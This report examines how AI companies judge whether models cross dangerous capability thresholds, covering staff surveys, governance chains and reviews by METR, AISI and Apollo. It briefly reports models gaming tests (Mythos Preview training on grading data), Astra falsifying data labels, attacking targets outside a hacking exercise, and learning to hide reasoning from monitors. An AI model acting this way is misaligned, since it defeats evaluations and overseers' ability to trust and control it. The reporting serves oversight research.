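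For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people from a wider range of roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. This time it set no rule in advance. It asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

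Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

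That was not quite accurate. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR reported that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up conversation, and one did not directly answer.

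Besides the survey, Anthropic had records of internal use, which included many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff reported that the model struggled to revise plans and keep track of large codebases. These failures are better evidence than the survey total, because a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher would have to do this kind of work.

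Even so, Anthropic called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that the company had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey, but thought every other company's system was worse.

### Why "under 50%" can't support "very low"

Anthropic later used the survey to support a stronger claim. Its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low" because the company's models were not capable enough. The survey was the main evidence for that limit on their capabilities.

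Suppose all 16 people had privately put the chance at 45%. They all would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. Surveying 1,000 people wouldn't solve this problem, because "unlikely" covers everything from 0% to just under 50%.

A conclusion of "very low" risk requires a much smaller probability that the model has the capability. For example, a company might want the overall risk of catastrophe to be below one in 1,000. If a model able to automate research would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company relies only on the model's limits, it has to show that the chance of the model having that capability is below 2%.

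Even the narrower decision about the threshold needs a more detailed answer than "under 50%". A 50% cut-off makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, as in the earlier example, the company should treat the model as above the threshold once the chance exceeds 10%. "Under 50%" doesn't show whether the respondent put the chance above or below 10%.

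The survey had a different kind of margin because its question covered three months of further improvements. Someone who answered "unlikely" probably thought the existing version was even less likely to qualify. The survey is therefore reasonable supporting evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it doesn't give a probability low enough for the Risk Report's conclusion. METR agreed with that conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report.

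### METR's other objections

METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, especially when they had to predict what better scaffolding would achieve with a model they had barely used. It based this partly on its own trials of programmers. In the best known, from 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overestimated Opus 4.6, which would make their doubts about it more reassuring. But they could still have underestimated how much three months of work on scaffolding would add.

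METR considered the wording a smaller problem. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, and its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could easily have guessed which answer would be more convenient for the company.

The follow-up conversations could also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people who had rated the model highly. The follow-up could therefore lower the count but not raise it. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and rated the model too low, Anthropic would not have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries.

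METR listed the small sample as a minor issue too. Even if 16 randomly chosen people had all answered "unlikely", about one in six of Anthropic's technical staff could still have disagreed.

A larger problem was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully replace junior researchers, but AI could greatly speed up research without doing so. METR gave the example of models that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Even a perfectly designed survey about replacement could miss this speed-up.

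METR recommended several repairs:

- an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a free choice of percentage;
- a larger sample and neutral wording;
- a description of how much access each person had to the model, and for how long;
- other early indicators, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

Letting staff give any percentage would help most, because it would show whether they meant 2% or 45%. Their estimates could still be inaccurate, so the other indicators matter as well.

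METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report by disclosing that one respondent never directly answered and by adding the word "modest", since the survey question was about modest improvements to scaffolding. These corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate without changing the strength of its evidence.

### A safety argument in place of a clean answer

Anthropic had also prepared for ambiguous results. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument about misaligned goals. Anthropic had already promised such arguments when it released Opus 4.5, so it could comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

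Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that the company's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals. Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of such goals, and the company thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. The report also argues that even if the model sometimes behaved badly, its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make serious harm difficult under Anthropic's monitoring. The company concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

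One important advantage of this approach over a disputed determination is that it puts effort into showing that the model is safe to use, which matters more than whether it could replace one particular kind of employee. The argument for safety can draw on safeguards as well as the model's limits.

The sabotage argument still requires some judgement of capability. Anthropic relied on the model's weakness at long, complex tasks, which its saturated tests could no longer establish. The sabotage report also covers only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, so it does not address the risk that a model could speed up AI research dangerously while doing what its developers asked. Anthropic therefore needed the survey again for the Risk Report later that month.

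Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic no longer has to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher before it makes the argument against sabotage. The duty to make that argument now applies to models that have wide access to sensitive systems and at least moderate ability to act on their own. Anthropic calls this threshold similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and believes several of its earlier models would meet it.

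### Mythos Preview and the changed threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against a new threshold for automated research. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The first condition is much harder to meet than AI R&D-4. The second covers METR's concern about acceleration without full automation.

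The old tests were even less useful for Mythos Preview. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 on every task in the table, and only its compiler score was still below the cut-off. It also found ways to cheat. In the language-model task, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task, it trained on the data used to grade it. Anthropic excluded these runs from the scores.

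Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of scaffolding work. METR had sent Anthropic its draft objections in March. This time, Anthropic published the first answers without holding follow-up conversations, and said it suspected that such conversations would have lowered the numbers.

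Before any follow-up, five of 16 respondents had rated Opus 4.6 this highly, compared with apparently five of 18 for Mythos Preview. The share barely changed, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. The respondents and the exact questions may have differed, and samples this small can hide a large increase. Still, a survey that gives almost the same result for two such different models has much the same weakness as a saturated test.

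Anthropic based its determination mainly on daily use. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged from observation and conversations with staff that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed judgement but admitted that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

The company published examples of failures to illustrate the judgement. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial, and the user kept finding errors even after asking it to check its facts. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. These are serious weaknesses in a researcher, but a few selected examples don't show how often they occur. In a task set by outside testers, the model rediscovered four of five important ideas from unpublished research,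 while Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced engineer might have needed up to a week to find and test those four.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic also introduced a measure that did not depend on staff opinions. The company combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score per model, using a method based on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. It then compared the recent rate of improvement in its best models with the earlier rate. If the rate had not risen, AI could hardly be speeding up progress, which would rule out the second part of the threshold.

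Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. The measurement was noisy, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Like the old tests, the new measure could not rule out the capability, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement.

Anthropic's four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the acceleration included interviews with the people involved, which traced the identifiable gains to human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but could not publish the details. The trend also reflected help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. This is a good reason not to blame Mythos Preview for past acceleration, but it doesn't show how the model would affect future progress. Anthropic also looked into several early claims that the model had made major research contributions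 and found the contributions smaller than claimed.

The fourth reason concerned productivity, which staff estimated was about four times higher with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Anthropic argued that progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. It estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

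If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, at which a fourfold productivity gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the rate of progress and put Mythos Preview at the threshold. The determination therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the exponent, which the system card does not state, and on staff estimates of their own productivity, which METR had already warned against trusting.

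Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

### Later models in 2026

Anthropic could assess some later models by comparing them with others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had research abilities comparable to Claude Mythos 5's, and again judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Such comparisons save work, but they are only as reliable as the judgement about the model used for comparison.

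Mythos 5 needed its own assessment in June because it was the most capable model Anthropic had trained. Anthropic placed it "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and found its progress in line with the expected trend. METR's testing was consistent with this. Outside testing improves on a determination that rests mainly on the company's own staff.

The August Risk Report was less reassuring. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, notes that capabilities were growing faster than linearly but still fell short of the policy's definition of a doubling. Anthropic rated the risk "low", but the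 blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction in the rating and noted that the best task-based tests were saturated.

For the next release, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at "low". It again described the model as well below its researchers and engineers, with an effect on research speed "in line with current trends". METR's test results were again consistent with this assessment.

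These determinations sound firmer than the one for Mythos Preview, and METR's testing gives them some independent support. But they sound firmer partly because the threshold is higher, since a model that is far from replacing an entire research staff may still be able to replace a junior researcher. Being on trend is also only limited reassurance if the trend has already steepened. Anthropic could make the judgement easier to check by regularly giving its models a random sample of the work it assigns to junior researchers and publishing the share they complete without help.

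## How a disputed result moves up inside a company

When a determination rests on judgement, as Anthropic's did for Mythos Preview, the outcome can depend on who reviews the evidence and who makes the final decision. The table shows how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide these roles in their published policies. Anthropic's column covers version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

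| | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Capabilities Report, author not specified | Capability Report | Critical capability assessment, author not specified |
| Challenge | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | Feedback from internal and outside reviewers | Legal, compliance and safety reviews |
| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
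| Power to overrule | Board | Not specified | Not specified |
| Informed | Board's safety committee, staff on request | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust, staff in summary | Government authorities in some cases |

### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the Capabilities Report. If the result is unclear, the group can ask for a deep dive or seek independent expert opinions. It also has the final say on whether the framework applies to a model when that is in doubt.

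In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the group has limited independence from "leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendations, accepts any remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model. It can also act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

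This arrangement is defensible because one person is accountable for the decision and a divided group can't hold up urgent safety measures. But the person who can reject the group's advice also runs the business that would lose money from a delay.

The framework is also unclear about whether leadership can reject the group's finding or only the safeguards it recommends. One passage has the group "determine" that a model has crossed a threshold and then recommend safeguards, but an appendix gives leadership "all final decisions". If leadership accepts the finding but rejects a safeguard, it knowingly takes on a risk. If it rejects the finding, the model officially stays below the threshold, and there may be no recorded risk for anyone to accept. In a borderline case, rejecting the finding would be easier to defend and harder for outsiders to notice.

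Of the three policies, OpenAI's gives the company's board the clearest power to override decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework doesn't require the committee to see a disputed result before release, so the board might step in only after customers have started using the model. OpenAI could then withdraw a model it hosts, but it couldn't recall published weights.

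### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, refers readers to the version 2 appendix for deployment decisions, so the basic chain stayed the same. For models in the European Union, it gives oversight to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. It also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This could help a reviewer who lost an argument, because the record would show what kind of new evidence should reopen the question.

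The May framework mentions that OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had passed it. OpenAI gives this as an example of a safety margin it has used and does not promise to do the same in future, so the Safety Advisory Group can cite the practice as a precedent but isn't bound by it.

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Disputed evidence would then come up for a decision during training, well before a release.

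OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

These reviews let someone object earlier, since employees who use a model outside the research environment can give it access to the internet and company systems. But 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage. The Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them.

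Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement about publishing it. Employees have less power to challenge a capability rating. They can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and raise concerns about how OpenAI applies its framework. OpenAI promises to investigate possible violations, but a questionable judgement reached by the proper process may not count as one.

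### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sent the Capability Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made "the ultimate determination". Internal teams and outside experts could comment on the evidence and on the two officials' conclusions. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had no standing committee to advise on or challenge these decisions, and that its internal reviewers could influence them only in some circumstances.

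Before deploying a model, Anthropic had to share its decision, the underlying report and the reviewers' feedback with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board approved changes to the policy itself, and the company consulted the trust about them. For individual models, both bodies had a right to information but no defined veto.

The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, approved training and deployment decisions, and received anonymous reports of violations. These roles could conflict. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising a way to send complaints about the officer's conduct to board members. It also promised protection from retaliation for people who reported violations.

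The officer still had a central role under version 3, and judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. But version 3 moved the main decision from individual thresholds to the overall risk described in Risk Reports, so the rest of the 2025 chain may have changed.

Version 3 also reduced the actions that follow automatically from a decision. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to pause training of more capable models if it could not provide the protections they required. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 removed the company's unilateral pause commitments, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. An internal reviewer who convinces the company that a model is more dangerous than expected may therefore still have to persuade it to pause.

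### Google's unnamed reviewers

Google's framework used to be more specific about who might review a model. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named three councils: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 added a short section on governance that mentions "escalation procedures" but doesn't identify who uses them or who makes the final decision.

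This matters most for a borderline result. If a model has reached a critical level, the governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model externally. If the assessment finds that the model has not reached any critical or tracked level, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework without the same approval. The people who judge which side of the threshold the model is on could therefore clear the model themselves, unless Google's unpublished procedures require someone else to agree.

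Google may well have procedures for escalating disputed results. When it could not determine whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons, it prepared an internal safety case instead of treating the model as cleared. But its published framework doesn't guarantee the same treatment for the next model.

### When reviewers disagree

The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can settle a split in the group, apparently without a majority. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave two people the "ultimate determination", a phrase that leaves unclear whose view would prevail if they disagreed. Google's framework has no published rule for a split.

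A simple vote can also hide important information. Suppose four of five reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a model has reached a threshold, and the fifth thinks the chance is 40%. They would vote four to one that the model should not be treated as above the threshold, but their average estimate is 12%, which is over the 10% cut-off in the earlier example. An executive who heard only the group's conclusion wouldn't know that the decision was close.

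OpenAI commits to documenting the reports made to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and "SAG's decision and reasoning". The framework doesn't require the group to record dissenting views or pass them on to leadership. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but that reasoning can include only the view that prevailed.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made it easier for an objection to reach people outside management, even if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rejected it. The company had to send reviewers' feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with a deployment decision. This helped only if the company summarised the feedback accurately. A summary can hide an unclear answer, as the company's count of 0 out of 16 did in the Opus 4.6 survey.

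A company could avoid much of this problem by asking each reviewer for a written probability before the group meets and sending all the estimates to the person who decides. Even if the company published only an anonymous range, such as 5% to 40%, readers would learn more than they would from a statement that the group considered the capability unlikely.

### Time for review before a launch

OpenAI's framework requires tests before deployment but sets no minimum time for the Safety Advisory Group to review the results. The group can in effect ask for more time by requesting a deep dive, but leadership can go ahead without waiting for it. The framework has a fast track for urgent reviews when a severe risk develops quickly, but no rule that stops a launch until reviewers have finished. The group must also try to keep its safeguard recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible"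 while still reducing the risk.

Anthropic's duty to inform its board and trust before deployment had a similar limitation. Without a minimum notice period, a company can meet such a duty by sending the documents the day before a launch.

A short review can still be careful. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, but by then it had been investigating the model for weeks. A new result just before a planned release is more dangerous, because asking for another week has an obvious downside and an uncertain benefit. A fixed period between the final evidence report and the release would make that request routine.

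EconoTimes reported that OpenAI delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

These delays are the closest thing to a public example of escalation changing an outcome. They show that safety concerns can delay a launch, but the account doesn't identify who made the decision, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the evidence concerned the model's capabilities or its safeguards. There appears to be no clear public case of a chief executive or board changing a capability rating because reviewers disagreed.

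It may have happened without becoming public, because companies usually publish the final rating without the recommendations that came before it. From outside, a successful objection, an overruled objection and a unanimous decision can all look the same.

### How these arrangements score

Stelling and colleagues' comparison of frameworks gives a rough measure of these arrangements. They used 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas, including governance. For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

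The median governance score across 12 companies was 20%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 75% by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the same weights. Anthropic had the highest actual score, at 49%, while OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

| Governance criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Highest score |
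|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management risk committee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Challenge to management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% (OpenAI and two others) |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |

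The gap between 20% and 75% partly reflects that OpenAI and Anthropic are strong in different areas. OpenAI also scored 90% for its advisory committee, while Anthropic scored 10%. Each could improve by copying a commitment the other had already put in writing, which weakens any claim that such commitments are impractical. The researchers suggest that companies can improve governance quickly more easily than risk analysis, because they can borrow established governance practices from other industries.

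Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished procedures would score badly. They scored Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0. Both have since been replaced, but the governance section Google added in version 3.1 still names no decision-maker. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that received several of the highest governance scores.

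A company can also score highly for having an oversight body, even if that body has little power. OpenAI got 90% for an advisory group, although its leadership appoints the members and can ignore their advice. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make risk decisions or to challenge them. Risk managers usually separate these roles so that nobody checks their own work. The officer shared the final determination with the chief executive, so the job looks more like making decisions. That would leave Anthropic without a senior official whose main task was to challenge them.

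A company that reached the 75% ceiling might still handle a disputed result badly. The governance criteria cover escalation and channels for reporting concerns, but none specifically addresses recording dissent or setting a minimum review time. The ceiling also combines bodies from different companies, and these bodies have never had to work together. A company with G42's risk committee, Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's advisory group would still need a rule for whose judgement prevails when they disagree about a model.

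## What outside reviewers can settle

When a company can't settle a borderline result internally, or settles it too easily, it can turn to outside reviewers. They can run new tests on the model, check the company's own tests, or judge whether the company's argument supports its conclusion.

New tests help most when a low score may reflect weak elicitation, or when the company's own tests are saturated or contaminated.

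Checking the company's tests can reveal miscounts, scoring errors and awkward results that a summary left out. The reviewer needs the underlying data to do this, and the check reveals nothing about abilities the company didn't test.

Judging the argument takes the least access. Anyone who has read the questions in Anthropic's staff survey can see that the survey doesn't establish a "very low" risk, but they can't tell from the questions whether the risk is low.

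If a threshold's wording is unclear, a reviewer can point this out or propose a reading, but the company has to fix it.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* checks Anthropic's evidence and assesses its argument. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

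The review took nine weeks. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the staff survey's questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the Risk Report, and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. The team could discuss these with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. It also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

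METR sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR judged the Risk Report as it stood that day. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR published both on 8 May and recommended the original.

METR assessed the main claims on three points: whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. Evidence and reasoning could each receive one of three grades:

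- **Sufficient:** no issues, or only minor ones that were unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant issue(s):** at least one problem that created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the key conclusion.
- **Critical issue(s):** at least one problem severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

These are the grades in the updated version:

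| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Presentation of evidence | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
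| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| Risk Reports must cover more if Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

In the original version of its review, METR also found a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR removed this point from the updated version because it expected a correction, but it kept its main objections to the reasoning.

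METR was uncertain about the second claim partly because AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without giving an argument for doing so. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity.

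### Why evidence from after the release decided the question

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the Risk Report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. Anthropic's private answers helped, particularly its analysis of internal use and its examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed evidence from elsewhere.

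Some of that evidence came from METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The rest came from months of public use, after which METR knew of no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against such an ability if people would have been likely to notice and report it. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that the model has the ability, and thinks that if it does, there is a 90% chance that credible public reports will appear within three months. If none appear, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 1%. If reports would appear only half the time, it falls to about 5%, which is still above the 2% limit in the earlier example.

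Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model, and could get it only by releasing the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion about risk but doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time. A company also can't use public experience to clear a model that only its own staff use, although automated AI research would probably begin with such a model.

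METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed with its conclusion. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The grading scale partly hides this dependence on later evidence. An issue counts as critical only if it makes METR disagree with the conclusion, so evidence from elsewhere can lower a gap in the company's argument from critical to significant. METR acknowledged that without the external evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the answers were inadequate. A separate grade for the evidence available on the day of the decision would show this dependence to someone who reads only the table.

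The review also came too late to help with Anthropic's next major decision. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had already assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly did not cover.

### Anthropic's power to block publication

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none.

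However, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR explained that the two organisations were still piloting the process and that it aims to limit companies to redactions in future.

There is no sign that the veto softened this review, in which METR says plainly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR was also allowed to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. Publishing the original alongside the updated version was another good safeguard, because readers can see which criticisms METR dropped and why.

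The veto still makes it hard to learn from published reviews as a group. If companies can block the harshest ones, the rest will look reassuring whatever the reviewers found. Reviewers who want to publish may also tone down their criticism before a company asks them to.

METR had already agreed to narrower terms for another project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside the companies' control. The companies let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. They could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but "had no editorial control", according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic accepted those terms in the same period, so it doesn't seem to need a general veto to protect its secrets.

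### Outside tests of Astra

In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and promised to test Astra's capabilities with government agencies and AI safety organisations. The system card describes work by Irregular, SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

| Tester | Time and access | Subject | Main finding |
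|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Isolated systems without public internet, no duration given | Cyber capability | Large improvement, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| SecureBio | Several versions, including one that doesn't refuse biology requests, no duration given | Biology | Highest scores yet on two virology tests, no gain on two other tests |
| AISI | "Limited" time, some planned tests unfinished | Monitoring and alignment | Abilities that could help the model evade monitoring |
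| Apollo | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | Deception and sabotage | Little misbehaviour, but weak evidence |

Only Irregular's published results bear directly on the Critical cyber rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but doesn't say whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

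Irregular's details make the comparison with that definition harder. In one test, Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser and ran its own code inside the affected process. But Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, a protection that an attacker would normally also have to break through. The result confirms that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in real software, but not that it can defeat a hardened browser, as OpenAI's experts reported.

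Astra's failure on all seven of the hardest challenges is limited evidence against OpenAI's rating, because a model that could solve 35% of such challenges would fail all seven about 5% of the time. The difficulty labels are also only predictions. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the Hard group. Astra may also have done worse because it had no internet access, which OpenAI's own experts gave it.

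OpenAI's determination therefore rests mainly on its own expert-led tests. Outsiders could check some of that work without repeating it. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of the affected software, who can confirm that the flaws are real and were previously unknown. An independent reviewer with the full records could also check whether anybody gave Astra hints during its 41 hours of work on the browser, though the system card doesn't mention such a check.

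Apollo's results show why a reviewer may decline to settle a question. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this level of awareness and the short testing time.

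### What government institutes add

AISI tested how much Astra could do without writing out its reasoning, which many monitors read. On competition mathematics, Astra could solve about half of the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. AISI did not finish testing Astra as an agent or check whether Astra could actually evade a monitor, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

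AISI's other test complicated OpenAI's finding that Astra was better aligned than Sol. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 simulations, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 simulations. In a post on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

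Both findings can be true because OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. Astra also often considered that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, and AISI was still investigating how much this affected Astra's behaviour. But AISI's test revealed a weakness that OpenAI's favourable overall results could easily have hidden.

Government institutes can also compare models from rival companies on the same tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested for hacking, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Together with earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview, this suggested that the recent gains were not limited to one company. Such a comparison can reveal that two companies have rated similar models differently, but it can't show which rating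 is right because the companies' thresholds differ.

More companies are giving governments early access. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes them as covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research. The public can use the results to judge a company's rating only if CAISI or the company publishes them.

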